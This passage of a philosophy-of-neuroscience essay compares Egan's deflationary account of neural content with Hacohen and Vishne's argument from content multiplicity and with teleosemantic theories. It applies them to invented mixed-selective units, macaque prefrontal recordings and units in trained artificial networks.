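| moving left | 10,000 | 9,900 | 49.7% |
| red and moving left | 100 | 19,800 | 99.5% |
| red or moving left | 19,900 | 0 | 0% |

All four rows describe the same 19,900 activations. Hacohen and Vishne use a single stimulus, a green object moving left, to show how the verdicts differ. Given that stimulus, a state with the content "red or left" is correct, but one with the content "red" would be mistaken.

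The error rate also depends on the environment, even if the unit works the same way. If each property occurs on a fraction p of inputs, the share of activations that are mistaken is (1 − p)/(2 − p) when the assigned content is "red" and twice that when it is "red and moving left". For example, when half of all objects are red and half are moving left, a third of activations are mistaken for "red" and two thirds for "red and moving left".

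The gloss "red or moving left" has no errors here only because the example has no noise, so the lack of errors need not revive the disjunction problem. If random fluctuations pushed r up to 5 on one in a thousand of the 980,100 inputs with neither property, they would add about 980 mistaken activations, and the gloss's error rate would rise to about 4.7%. Adding "or noise" to the gloss would bring the rate back to zero. The correlations allow this, but the new gloss would be useless for separating the animal's successes from its failures, which is one of Egan's reasons for having a gloss.

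Another of Egan's remarks is harder to apply to mixed units. In Egan's précis, a run is accurate when the state's normal stimulus conditions cause the state, and a mistake otherwise. Redness and leftward motion are equally normal causes of this unit's activity, so the remark on its own favours "red or moving left". A theorist who prefers "red" needs a reason to treat one of the two usual causes as abnormal, and the animal's task could provide it. If the animal lives on red berries and wastes time on things that move left, the activations for moving objects are failures at finding food.

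A realist will want to know which row gives the true error rate. Egan thinks there is no true rate until someone supplies a gloss, which brings "determinate content and correctness conditions", as she writes in her book. Chirimuuta quotes this passage in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal* and objects to what Egan infers from the causal theory. Chirimuuta argues that if scientific explanations may refer only to causal processes, their failure to account for representation is no reason to think it less real than what they do describe.

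That objection applies to the invented unit too. A description in terms of sums and thresholds cannot include mistakes about redness, so their absence does not show that the unit makes none. The table illustrates Egan's view, but her argument still depends on whether some natural fact favours one row over the others.

### Which glosses fit the reader

How the system uses a state is an obvious place to look for such a fact, since Egan herself requires a gloss to fit that use. In the next table, a false alarm means that the reader switches on for an object that does not fit the gloss, and a miss means that it stays off for an object that does. The numbers are again per million inputs, with each property present in 1% of them.

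| Gloss | Threshold 7.5: false alarms | Threshold 7.5: misses | Threshold 2.5: false alarms | Threshold 2.5: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 0 |
| red and moving left | 0 | 0 | 19,800 | 0 |
| red or moving left | 0 | 19,800 | 0 | 0 |

The 99.5% error rate for "red and moving left" came from assigning that content to every activation. In the animal with the high threshold, an output of 5 does nothing, so there is little reason to count it as an error. If we assign "red and moving left" only to an output of 10, the errors disappear.

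So the deflationary account limits what we can say the unit represents. It rules out "blue" if the unit's activity has no connection with blue things. It also rules out "neither red nor moving left" as a gloss on activity, because it would be wrong every time the unit worked properly. With the low threshold, the account gives us no reason to say "red and moving left", because the reader switches on for thousands of objects with only one of the properties.

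"Red" is a harder case. Hacohen and Vishne discuss a neuron whose firing is half of X plus half of Y, and conclude that it tracks neither variable because nobody could work out the value of either from its firing alone. This is a strict standard. An output of 0 or 10 settles whether the object is red, and any activity raises the probability of red from 1% to about 50%. If an experimenter used only objects that were not moving left, the unit would detect red perfectly. "Red" would be a reasonable gloss on that experiment's results, but a poor one on the unit's behaviour outside the laboratory.

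Use excludes many glosses, and teleosemanticists, who call such a reader a consumer, hold that it can fix content without the theorist's interests. Egan would presumably answer, as she does about the frog, that the choice of gloss still depends on those interests. Suppose the reader with the low threshold triggers a strike, and the edible insects in this habitat are exactly the things that are red or moving left. "Red or moving left" and "food" then produce the same two columns of zeros. Egan suggests that "fly" emphasises what normally causes the frog's state, while "frog food" emphasises what the state leads to. A theorist could choose between the two glosses on this unit in the same way.

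### Short glosses and lists

A conjunctive unit with r = 10XY is active only for red objects that are moving left, so "red and moving left" is a short and exact gloss. The gloss for a polysemantic unit is a list, such as "mountain or highway". Both units compute a definite function and correlate with definite conditions, so a deflationist can say that the difference between them is how useful their glosses are to us.

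Neither the number of words nor the word "or" explains this usefulness. "Red or moving left" is as short as "red and moving left", and a gloss on the conjunctive unit's silence would also be a list, because when that unit is silent the object is either not red or not moving left. When the unit that adds is silent, the object is neither red nor moving left, which is not a list. We get lists for one kind of unit and not the other partly because we usually gloss activity and ignore silence.

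How much we can infer from a unit's activity matters more. We can infer both the object's colour and its direction from the activity of the conjunctive unit. When a polysemantic unit is active, we can infer only that at least one item on the list is present, which is less helpful the longer the list is.

Egan's "edgedow" also stood for a list, edges and shadows, but a textbook for Earth can leave out the shadows because the mechanism's states do not correlate with them there. All the items on a polysemantic unit's list, however, may occur in the same environment. If they do, shortening the list means counting some of the unit's regular activations as mistakes, as happened with "red".

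Egan allows Marr's untidy list of causes to be replaced by a content closer to the mechanism. The same approach could work for the mountain-and-highway unit if the two kinds of photograph share some visual pattern. In the invented unit, redness and leftward motion have nothing in common except that each activates one of the unit's inputs, so a gloss of this kind would only repeat the mathematical description.

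A short gloss does not by itself mark a real difference in how a system uses a unit. If people coined a word for "mountain or highway", the unit would have a short gloss, but nothing in the network would have changed.

The retina is a better test. *The retina is a somatosensory organ* discusses phosphenes, flashes that people see without any light, as evidence that pressure on the eye activates retinal ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain. If recordings of these cells' responses were enough to settle what they represent, we would have to conclude that they represent both visual and bodily stimuli. But neuroscientists say that the cells represent visual stimuli, and consider the combined description absurd.

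Convenience may be part of the reason for the short gloss "light", but phosphenes suggest another. People see light when their ganglion cells respond to pressure, which suggests that later stages of the visual system respond to this activity much as they do when light causes it. This fact about how later stages use the activity supports the gloss. The paper assumes, unlike Egan, that what neurons represent does not depend on scientists' interests. Egan could accept the fact about use, put it in the theory proper and treat "light" as a convenient way to express it.

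Uniform use does not always go with a short gloss, though. The invented unit outputs 5 for an object that is only red and 5 for an object that is only moving left. A reader with no other input has to respond to both in the same way, so the use is completely uniform even though the gloss is a list. If the reader also received −5 from another unit whenever something moved left, only the 5 for redness would remain, and the system could respond to redness alone. That response would depend on at least two units, so the single unit's gloss would no longer describe the use.

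The origin of a polysemantic unit can also distinguish it from a conjunctive one. Scherlis and colleagues analyze when superposition is worth the interference it causes in a simplified network with too few units. In their model, features share capacity only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis is high when rare, extreme values account for much of a feature's variation. A feature present on 1% of inputs has a kurtosis of about 98, while one present on half of them has a kurtosis of 1.

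A network may combine rare features in one polysemantic unit to save space, even if the combination has no value for its task. A conjunctive unit, by contrast, can be worth having because the combination matters to the task, as when a cue earns a reward only in a certain context. The two kinds of unit therefore differ in more than their usefulness to us. But these differences in origin and use concern frequencies, weights and effects on performance, all of which Egan can describe without a gloss.

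### Units with no useful gloss

Some units may have no useful gloss. For example, a unit in an artificial network might multiply each of a thousand inputs by a different weight, add the results and output the total if it is above zero. We know every weight, so we can calculate the unit's output for any input. But dozens of unrelated things activate it, with exceptions to each.

Egan allows for structures without cognitive content. Her example is a mechanism in an environment where its states no longer help the creature with the relevant task. The imaginary unit is different because it may well help the network perform its task. A deflationist can still say that the unit has a causal role and a mathematical content, and that nobody has found a useful gloss for it. A realist has to decide whether the unit represents something we have no words for or represents nothing, even if it contributes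 as much as neighbouring units that are easy to describe.

The deflationist's answer is simpler, but it gives us little insight. According to Egan, mathematical descriptions deepen our understanding by placing a mechanism in a class we already know well, such as devices that subtract vectors. "A weighted sum with a cut-off" places the unit only in a very general class, and the thousand weights just make the description more precise. The theory proper would predict everything the unit does without showing how it helps the network recognise anything.

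On Egan's view, such a theory can be complete even if we find it hard to follow. Someone who thinks an explanation must make its subject intelligible will not be satisfied. The deflationist can also suggest that we have chosen the wrong vehicle. If the network spreads its features over many units, a pattern of activity across them may have a short gloss even when no single unit does.

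## The argument from one neural population with several contents

A second unit can remove an ambiguity that the first leaves open. Hacohen and Vishne pair their neuron that fires at half of X plus half of Y with one that subtracts the second half instead of adding it:

n₁ = (X + Y)/2

n₂ = (X − Y)/2

The table works this out for four situations, with firing rates in arbitrary units.

| X | Y | n₁ | n₂ | n₁ + n₂ | n₁ − n₂ |
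|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 5 |

The sum of the two rates gives X and their difference gives Y, but one rate alone does not determine either variable (n₁, for example, is 4 in three of the four situations).

Neuroscientists picture such a population as a space with one axis for each neuron, so the activity of all the neurons at one moment is a point. In the first situation the point is (4, 2). If only X rises, the point moves in the direction (1, 1), and if only Y rises, it moves in the direction (1, −1). A direction along which activity varies with one feature is called a coding dimension. These two are at right angles, so moving along one doesn't change the position along the other.

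The population can therefore misrepresent one feature while representing the other correctly. Suppose X is 6 and Y is 2, but some disturbance adds 1 to both firing rates. The sum, which represents X, is now 8, but the difference, which represents Y, is still 2, so the population misrepresents only X. A disturbance that added 1 to the first neuron's rate alone would make both values wrong.

Hacohen and Vishne use the term "content multiplicity" for cases where one vehicle carries several distinct contents. They argue that this is normal in current neuroscience and favours pragmatic accounts such as Egan's over any account in which nature alone fixes content. Their paper is a preprint, which Vishne's *Publications* page lists under 2024 without a journal.

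### Motion and colour in the prefrontal cortex

Their main example comes from *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013). Two macaques learned to judge a display of flickering dots. On each trial, some of the dots moved together to the left or right, and some were red while the rest were green. A cue told the monkey whether to judge the motion or the colour, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. Both monkeys mostly followed the relevant feature, although the irrelevant one still had a weak effect on their choices.

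The researchers analysed 388 responses from single cells and 1,014 from small clusters of cells, recorded in and around a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements. Most responses depended on more than one of four variables: motion, colour, the monkey's choice and the context set by the cue. Some depended on only one, but they did not form a separate group.

To separate these mixed signals, Mante and colleagues reduced the activity to its 12 most prominent patterns, then used regression to find a direction for each of the four variables. In monkey A, the population's position along the motion axis tracked the direction and strength of the motion in both contexts, and its position along the colour axis did the same for colour. When the monkey was judging motion, the colour signal still reached the prefrontal cortex and was only slightly weaker than when it was judging colour. Hacohen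 and Vishne conclude that the population represented motion and colour at the same time and through the same states.

Hacohen and Vishne describe the coding dimensions as roughly orthogonal (at right angles), but the analysis made the axes orthogonal as one of its steps. Mante and colleagues found that the patterns for different variables differed enough to separate, except in monkey F, where the patterns for colour and choice were too strongly correlated. They also recorded most of the cells in separate sessions and averaged over trials, so the "single neural state" that carries both contents is a reconstruction. Still, the argument needs only one population with two separable contents, and the data from monkey A are good evidence of that for motion and colour.

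### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Neuroscientists ascribe several distinct contents to one and the same population state.
2. To represent X is to represent only X.
3. A vehicle can therefore have several contents only if it has each of them relative to a different factor.
4. Nature supplies such factors but does not single out any one of them. Researchers do.

It follows, according to Hacohen and Vishne, that the contents of these states depend partly on researchers.

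Hacohen and Vishne explain the second and third premises by comparing representation with marriage. In most countries, a person can have many friends but only one legal spouse. Someone could still have two legal spouses if one country recognised the first marriage and another country the second. Each marriage would be exclusive under its own country's law. They think that a neural state can likewise have two contents only relative to different coding dimensions, tasks, biological functions or downstream effects.

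### How many vehicles are there?

The first premise is partly a claim about how scientists talk, and that part is well supported. Mante and colleagues write that single prefrontal neurons "appeared to represent several different task-related signals at once". But scientists do not ascribe a content for everything that affects a cell. *The retina is a somatosensory organ* shows this with the case of pressure on the eye.

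A realist can accept all this and still deny that one vehicle has two contents. In the two-neuron example, the sum of the firing rates and the difference between them are different physical quantities. A downstream cell that both neurons excite would respond to the sum, while a cell that the first neuron excites and the second inhibits would respond to the difference. The realist could then say that the sum represents X and the difference represents Y, so each vehicle has one content.

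Hacohen and Vishne hold that the vehicle has to be the whole population, because a coding dimension usually depends on many neurons, none of which tracks the feature by itself. This shows that the two supposed vehicles share neurons, but not that they are the same vehicle. The air in a tyre has both a temperature and a pressure, which are different properties even though they depend on the same molecules. Hacohen and Vishne also say that to find what a population tracks, we look only at activity along the coding dimension. That activity is only one aspect of the population's full state.

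Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, defends a realism of this kind. He agrees that in areas such as the prefrontal cortex we cannot assign different contents to different groups of cells, because individual cells respond to a mixture of variables. He thinks we can still tell vehicles apart by the distinguishable influence each task variable has on the population's activity over time. By that standard, motion and colour have different vehicles in monkey A, and the first premise is false.

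This reply faces a problem, because even a two-neuron space has infinitely many directions, and each gives some quantity. For example, 3n₁ + n₂ equals 2X + Y, which nobody would call a representation unless something used it. The realist therefore has to pick out the real vehicles either by facts about downstream use or by the features they track. The second option raises the question of whether vehicles are independent of content at all.

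A fixed direction may also be too simple a vehicle. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that the prefrontal code for each variable has several dimensions and changes during a trial, from a steady build-up to a rotating pattern. The vehicle for motion would then be a changing pattern, which is harder to describe but could still differ from the vehicle for colour.

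### Maps and exclusive contents

Hacohen and Vishne give two reasons for the second premise. The first draws on Franz Brentano's idea that a mental state is directed towards an object. They argue that being directed towards one thing is not being directed towards another. The second concerns accuracy, since to say that a neuron represents red is also to say that strong firing for anything else is a mistake.

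A walker's map seems to be a counterexample. It shows height with contour lines and woodland with green shading, so at one spot it may show both that the ground is 300 metres high and that trees cover it. The map seems to represent both of these, and not merely relative to some factor.

Replying that the contour lines and the shading are two vehicles would help the realist with the first premise, because it would make the map like the sum and the difference of the firing rates.

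The map might instead have the single content "300 metres high and wooded". Hacohen and Vishne allow such conjunctive contents, as well as disjunctive ones such as "red or moving left". They speak of exclusivity rather than determinacy partly because philosophers often contrast determinate contents with disjunctive ones. On their view, a state that represents "X and Y" does not represent X, and neither does a state that represents "X or Y".

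However, neither kind of content fits the map. If someone cuts down the trees, "300 metres high and wooded" becomes false even though the map is still right about the height, while "300 metres high or wooded" remains true even though the map is now wrong about the trees. To describe the map properly, we need two contents that can be true or false separately. Hacohen and Vishne want the same for neural populations. They value orthogonal coding dimensions because these let a population misrepresent one feature and still represent another correctly.

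Hacohen and Vishne's argument from accuracy does not rule out two contents of this sort. It shows that a state representing red is mistaken about colour when the object is green, but the same state could still be right that the object is moving left. These verdicts conflict only if each state must be simply right or simply wrong. Hacohen and Vishne could answer that calling a state "right about motion" already means judging it relative to one factor, as the third premise requires. That seems fair, but then the argument depends on whether such relative judgements need a researcher.

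The first two premises may also use "represent" in different senses. The first relies on neuroscientists' use of the word, and the second on a philosophical idea of aboutness. In a footnote, Hacohen and Vishne mention a 2023 study by Luis Favela and Edouard Machery which suggests that neuroscientists do not necessarily think of intentionality as philosophers do. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) distinguish several relations that neuroscientists study under the name of representation, including a response's sensitivity to a feature, its specificity to that feature, and its invariance to other features. In the two-neuron example, the sum is sensitive to X and invariant to Y, while the first neuron alone is sensitive to both.

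If neuroscientists who say that a population represents a feature mean only that its activity is sensitive to that feature and that later processes use this activity, then one population can represent several features at once. Hacohen and Vishne could reply that neuroscientists also speak of misrepresentation, which requires a standard of accuracy. But two standards of accuracy can apply to the same thing, as the map example shows.

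### Does relative content depend on researchers?

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Hacohen and Vishne consider a realist who says that evolution gave one neural state two functions through two separate selection processes. The state would represent X relative to the first function and Y relative to the second. They reply that "Mother Nature doesn't really do localizations", meaning that the two functions always come together. Appealing to the selection processes doesn't help, they say, because there are still two of them, and X becomes the content only if someone attends to one process and leaves out the other.

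But facts can be relative without depending on anyone's attention. A passenger who walks forwards at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 metres per second moves at 1 metre per second relative to the train and at 31 relative to the track. Neither frame of reference is privileged, and anyone who reports a velocity has to say which frame they mean. The passenger has both velocities whether or not anyone reports them. A realist can likewise say that a state represents X relative to one function and Y relative to another, and that researchers choose only which of these facts to mention.

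Hacohen and Vishne think that considering the two factors together destroys the relation. They imagine the two countries uniting under a new law that would not allow the person to be married to both spouses, and neither marriage would survive without its own country's legal system. But we can consider both countries together without uniting them and replacing their laws. While they remain separate, one sentence can truthfully report both marriages. Similarly, two functions can coexist without merging into a third.

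Hacohen and Vishne define "original content" as both intrinsic to the vehicle and entirely independent of external subjective considerations, which may make the argument seem stronger than it is. Content relative to a function is not intrinsic, because it depends on something besides the vehicle, but it could still be independent of what researchers want. Teleosemanticists already accept that content is not intrinsic in this strict sense, because they trace it to the history that gave a state its function.

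A realist who takes this route can assess a state's accuracy only relative to one of its contents. This seems harmless for motion and colour, because the two assessments concern different features. It would be harder to accept for Egan's frog, whose state is accurate of a lead pellet if it represents "small dark moving thing" but inaccurate if it represents "fly". Hacohen and Vishne are willing to say that the frog's state represents a disjunction of such possibilities. So a realist can accommodate the content multiplicity in their main example more easily than the indeterminacy that Egan relies on.

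The brain may also do some of the selecting. Mante and colleagues trained an artificial network on a similar task and studied how it ignored the irrelevant input. Both inputs entered the network at full strength in every context. After a brief pulse of input, the network's own activity strengthened the relevant feature's effect on the choice and reversed the irrelevant feature's effect. If the monkeys' brains work the same way, a realist who ties content to use could say that the population represents motion on motion trials and colour on colour trials, but never both at once.

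The monkeys' behaviour gives Hacohen and Vishne an answer to this. The irrelevant feature still had a weak effect on choices, so both signals were in use on the same trials. But the monkeys' brains, not a researcher, gave one of them much more weight.

Hacohen's own account leaves room for a similar reply. In *What Are Neural Representations?*, Hacohen (2022) holds that to represent X is to have the function of tracking X, and he takes his notion of function from Robert Cummins. Roughly, a part's function is what it contributes to whichever capacity of the larger system we want to explain. A researcher who chooses to explain how a monkey judges motion may find that the population contributes by tracking motion, but the researcher does not choose what the population contributes.

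Hacohen and Vishne call the role they give researchers "relatively modest". The factors are natural, and researchers only favour one over another. Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, suspects that under pressure such positions fall back into dualism, naturalism or the denial that there is any content. Hacohen and Vishne's position seems closest to naturalism. It does avoid one form of circularity. They limit their conclusion to the representations that neuroscientists posit, so the researchers' own thoughts could still have original content.

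### From some neural representations to all

Even if the argument works for populations with several contents, it does not immediately apply to a cell that tracks only one feature. Hacohen and Vishne extend it to all neural representations for two reasons. First, they expect multiple contents to become the norm as neuroscientists turn from single cells to populations, and they suggest that single cells may have several contents too. Second, they think that neuroscience should have one notion of representation, and that if only a pragmatic theory can explain the cases with several contents, that theory is probably right about the rest.

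The first reason supports requiring any theory of neural representation to allow for multiplicity, but it does not show that researchers help determine the content in every case. On Hacohen and Vishne's own account, researchers are needed only to favour one factor over another, so they are not needed when a state has just one relevant factor. A single theory could say that content is always relative to some factor and that researchers have a choice only when there are several. To show that there are always several, Hacohen and Vishne would need a more general argument, such as Egan's from indeterminacy.

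Neuroscience also may not need a single notion of representation. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, accept that "neural representation" is ambiguous but see this as a sign of a science in progress rather than a defect. Even if we want one notion for every case, we could start from the simpler cases. Someone who thinks nature fixes the content of a purely selective cell could ask why it wouldn't also fix the content of each coding dimension in a population.

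## What teleosemantic realism says about the same units

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Biologists call pumping its function and treat the noise as a by-product, because earlier hearts kept their owners alive by pumping. A heart that stops pumping still has that function but fails to perform it. Philosophers call such functions etiological because they depend on a thing's history, or etiology.

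Teleosemantics, the main realist alternative to Egan's view, explains how a state can misrepresent by distinguishing what something does from what it is supposed to do. A thing can have a function it rarely performs. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, although that is what sperm are for. So a teleosemanticist cannot reject a proposed content for a mixed-selective unit merely because it would make most of the unit's activations mistaken.

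### Three ways for functions to fix content

Ruth Millikan starts with the consumer, the process that uses a state. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, explains her theory with the dance that a honeybee performs after finding nectar. The dancing bee is the producer, and the bees that watch and fly out are the consumers. Suppose two seconds of vertical waggling sends them 400 metres towards the sun. In the past, such flights fed the hive when there was nectar at that spot, so the dance represents nectar 400 metres away towards the sun. In general, a state's content is the condition that explains why the behaviour it prompts in its consumer led to survival and reproduction. Millikan uses the least detailed explanation of this kind, so gravity is not part of the content, even though the flights also depended on it.

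Karen Neander holds that a state represents whatever the mechanism that produces it has the function of responding to. Her main example is the toad, which has cells in its visual system that respond to moving, worm-shaped things. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, reports that for Neander these cells represent a moving wormlike stimulus at a certain location. On this view, a toad that snaps at an inedible strip of the right shape has made no perceptual mistake, because its detector responded to what it is supposed to respond to.

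Shea starts with what the whole system achieves. He calls an output a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

- The system produces the output robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions.
- Natural selection, learning from feedback or the output's contribution to the organism's survival has stabilised it. Deliberate design can take the place of this history, but Shea sets design aside because it depends on the designer's thoughts.

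A component represents a condition if it correlates with that condition and the correlation plays an "unmediated" role in explaining how the system performs its task functions. The role is unmediated if the explanation does not also rely on a correlation between that condition and another one.

Shea illustrates this with a small machine that moves along a line until it reaches a power source, where it recharges. One register, r, varies with the machine's position, and another, t, holds the position of the power source. The machine computes δ = t − r and uses it to set its speed. If the source is at 10 and the machine is at 4, δ is 6 and the machine moves forward. At 10, δ is 0 and the machine stops. If a lamp at one end lights the line unevenly, r also correlates with brightness. But brightness helps to explain the machine's arrival only if we add that brightness varies with position, so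 r represents position.

This explanation does not require any one part of the machine to be the consumer. Shea considers that an advantage, because the brain has so many feedback loops and parallel routes that it is hard to say which part consumes which state. He also allows that some contents depend on a structural correspondence, such as the one between a rat's place cells and the layout of its surroundings.

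Teleosemantic accounts can assign very different contents to the same state, as Paul Pietroski's imaginary animals, the kimus, show. Kimus like the red of the setting sun, which draws them uphill at dusk, away from predators that hunt in the valleys and that kimus cannot detect. An account like Neander's favours the content "red". Shea accepts that if kimus are simple enough, their state represents the predator-free direction, although no predator has ever caused it.

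### Mixed units in an animal

None of these philosophers discusses the invented units from the earlier sections, so the verdicts below come from applying their definitions. As before, X is 1 if an object is red, and Y is 1 if it is moving left.

Suppose a conjunctive unit, r = 10XY, has a single reader, which triggers a strike. Suppose also that red insects moving left were edible in the animal's ancestral habitat, and that strikes at them kept its ancestors alive. For Millikan, the unit represents food, because food is what made the strikes succeed. Shea's account gives the same result, since colour and direction explain the feeding only if we add that such insects were edible. For Neander, the unit represents something red and moving left.

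So only one of the three accounts assigns conjunctive content to the conjunctive unit. Other units in the animal can still represent colour and direction. If one earlier unit detects redness and another detects leftward motion, Shea can say that they represent those features, because their correlations with the features explain how the later unit correlates with food.

Suppose one animal has both of the earlier readers attached to the linear unit, r = 5X + 5Y. The reader with a threshold of 2.5 turns the animal's head towards the object, and the reader with a threshold of 7.5 triggers a strike. Suppose also that in the ancestral habitat anything red or moving left was an animal, and so worth watching, but only things both red and moving left were food.

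On Millikan's account, an output of 10 then represents an animal for the first reader and food for the second. If an inedible red beetle goes by, moving left, the output is correct for the first reader and incorrect for the second. On Neander's account, what the output represents doesn't depend on the reader. An output of 5 represents an object with one of the two properties, and an output of 10 represents an object with both.

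Shea also accepts that one vehicle can have two contents if different processes use it for different purposes. A possible example is a signal in the worm *C. elegans* that drives the worm forward and also switches off a reflex that would resist the movement. Its content would be an instruction to move for one part of the worm and the information that the worm is moving for another.

But a component can have two uses and only one content. People have a brain register whose activity rises with the number of items they perceive, whether tones, flashes or objects. Suppose someone reports flashes by pressing a button and tones by moving a slider. Shea says that the register represents number in both uses, rather than flashes in one and tones in the other, because this better explains how people can compare the number of tones they heard with the number of objects they saw.

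Shea applies the same test to the monkeys that judged the motion or colour of dots. Here the content does include the features themselves, because the experimenters made the juice reward depend directly on them. He describes the prefrontal activity as one vehicle with two dimensions, one representing the main colour and the other the main direction of motion. He rejects the idea that the population represents colour only when the cue makes colour relevant, because this would overlook the difference each dimension makes on trials where the other feature is relevant.

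Some indeterminacy remains, because the colour signal could concern the majority of the dots or the overall density of colour. But the contents of different components must fit together. If the colour signal concerns the majority of the dots, the context signal must mean that the reward depends on the majority too. Shea thinks a system with more interacting parts will, for this reason, usually have more determinate contents.

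In the third case, random growth connects a unit to the signals for X and Y, so that r = 5X + 5Y, and nothing uses its output. None of the three accounts gives the unit a content, even though it responds exactly like the linear unit above.

Then suppose the animal grows up in a place where things that are red or moving left are edible. A reader happens to receive the unit's output, and the animal learns to approach when the reader switches on because approaching then leads to food. Shea's account now gives the unit the content "food", because learning stabilised the animal's approach to food. The account doesn't require that anything selected the unit's wiring. Millikan also accepts that learning by reward can create functions, so the reader could be a consumer.

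Neander's account is harder to apply, because nothing has selected the unit for responding to redness or leftward motion. A defender of her account could say that learning preserved the unit's connection to the reader because the unit responds to those things. The unit's content would then depend on whether preserving an existing response is enough to give it a function.

### Training as the selecting process

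Training is the obvious place to look for the function of a unit in an artificial network. In supervised training, a program gives the network an image, compares its output with the correct label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the weights have their current values largely because those values reduced the error.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, attributes to Butlin, to Coelho Mollo and Millière, and to Goldstein and Levinstein the idea that training confers functions. As the abstract describes the proposal, a state represents an outside feature if training selected the state for carrying information about that feature. Training differs from natural selection because it adjusts one network rather than favouring some members of a population over others. Shea's account accommodates this difference,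 since he treats learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right.

Shea applies his account to ALCOVE, a network that learns to sort objects into categories. Its input nodes respond to perceptual features, its middle nodes to particular examples, and its output nodes to categories. A middle node that correlates with one example also correlates with that example's category, and strengthening either correlation would improve the sorting equally. Shea takes the middle node to represent the example, because describing both the middle and output nodes as representing categories would leave out a step in how the network sorts.

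It is harder to assign content to the mountain-and-highway unit. Suppose later layers use it to choose both the label "mountain" and the label "highway". Its correlation with mountains helps explain the first label, and its correlation with highways helps explain the second. Shea considers arbitrary disjunctions poor candidates for causal explanation, so his account would favour two contents over the single content "mountain or highway". But neither label can depend on this unit alone, since other units are needed to tell mountains from highways. A realist may therefore prefer to assign the contents to patterns of activity across many units.

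This answer is more attractive if superposition produced the mixing. Training would then have favoured each feature because it improved the labels, while putting the features in the same unit only saved space. The overlap would be a by-product of something useful, like the sound a heart makes when it pumps blood.

On Neander's account, if training shaped the unit's responses to both kinds of scene, the unit instead represents "mountain or highway", or some visual pattern that both share. Millikan's account can treat later layers as consumers, but Shea doubts that this works when a consumer's output is only another representation. We would need to know what counts as success for that output, and this may depend on its content.

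The table compares these verdicts with the deflationist's. "Consumer-based" refers to Millikan's account, "producer-based" to Neander's and "task-based" to Shea's.

| Unit | Consumer-based | Producer-based | Task-based | Deflationist gloss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive unit, one reader | food | red and moving left | food | either, depending on the question |
| Linear unit, two readers, output of 10 | an animal for one reader, food for the other | red and moving left | an animal for one task, food for the other | any of these, depending on the question |
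| Random unit, unused | none | none | none | permitted, but with little purpose |
| Random unit after learning | food | unclear | food | "food" or "red or moving left" |
| Mountain-and-highway unit | one content for each label, if later layers are consumers | mountain or highway, or a shared pattern | one content for each label, or no content apart from a larger pattern | a list, or a shared pattern if someone finds one |

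Realists disagree about what the conjunctive unit represents, just as philosophers disagree about what the frog represents. A deflationist can use either answer but can't claim that it is the unit's real content.

### Training history or present use?

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that AI systems, because they are artefacts, get their functions from the purposes for which people build and use them rather than from training. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. For example, a chatbot may have the function of answering factual questions even if its developers trained it only to predict the next word.

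A component's function is then its contribution to the system's function. Engineers do not need to know about the component for it to have one. Ancient Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The builders could not have known this, but they wanted durable concrete, so according to the abstract, forming those structures was a function of the minerals. In the same way, a unit inside a network can have a function that nobody has discovered.

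The main argument for deployment functions is that interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of AI models, usually want to explain how a model's parts help or hinder the work people now use it for. That work may differ from what past training rewarded. Deployment functions also allow for error, because a component can fail to make its usual contribution to the system's job.

This is a good reason to use deployment functions to explain present performance, but it is less clear that they should replace etiological functions. An engineer who asks why a model does badly at a new job may need to know what training rewarded. Deployment functions also make content depend on people's intentions, though in a different way from Egan's gloss. Users' purposes set the job, but which components contribute to it is a fact that does not depend on the theorist's interests.

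In a thought experiment, engineers train one network to label photographs, and a second network with identical weights forms by chance in a faulty memory chip. The two give the same label for every image, and their units correspond one to one. On an etiological account, the trained network's states have contents and those of its accidental twin do not, at least at first.

Shea accepts this kind of result for biological systems. He thinks an animal produced by chance would begin to acquire contents once it learned from feedback or did things that helped it survive. But a network with frozen weights learns nothing, and the survival condition applies only to organisms, so the twin could run for years without gaining any content in either way. On the deployment account, it would gain the same contents as the trained network once someone used both to label photographs.

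A deflationist can use the same glosses from the beginning to explain how both networks label images, because the networks compute the same function and their units correlate with the same features of the photographs. Training explains how the first network came to have its weights, but knowing this would not help anyone predict the next label.

### Are the theorist's interests still at work?

Egan uses the frog to support her objection that Shea's account depends on the theorist's interests. She sees no objective sense in which the frog's state correlates more directly with nutritious flying objects than with flies or small dark moving things. "Nutritious flying object" gives the simplest explanation only because the theorist has already described the task as getting nutrients.

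Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science – Replies*, answers that the test concerns causes, not how easy an explanation is to follow. He describes a rat that has learned to reach food by setting off in a certain direction from location L. One of its place cells correlates with being at L and with a small black dot on the floor there. The rat reached the food because it set off from L. The dot played no part in this, just as a fly's blackness plays no part in nourishing the frog, so the cell represents L.

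A deflationist could object that the blackness helped cause the strike, and that without the strike the frog would not have eaten. To exclude the blackness, Shea has to ask more narrowly what about the object made the strike benefit the frog, once the frog had struck. The answer, that the object was nutritious, does not depend on who asks. But one could also ask what the detector was responding to, as Neander does, and get an equally objective answer.

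Shea's reply therefore works within his theory, which defines content partly by its link to stabilisation. It doesn't show that anything in nature makes this definition more correct than Neander's. He concedes that the facts may not settle whether the content is "fly" or "flying nutritious object", and he expects some indeterminacy in such a simple system.

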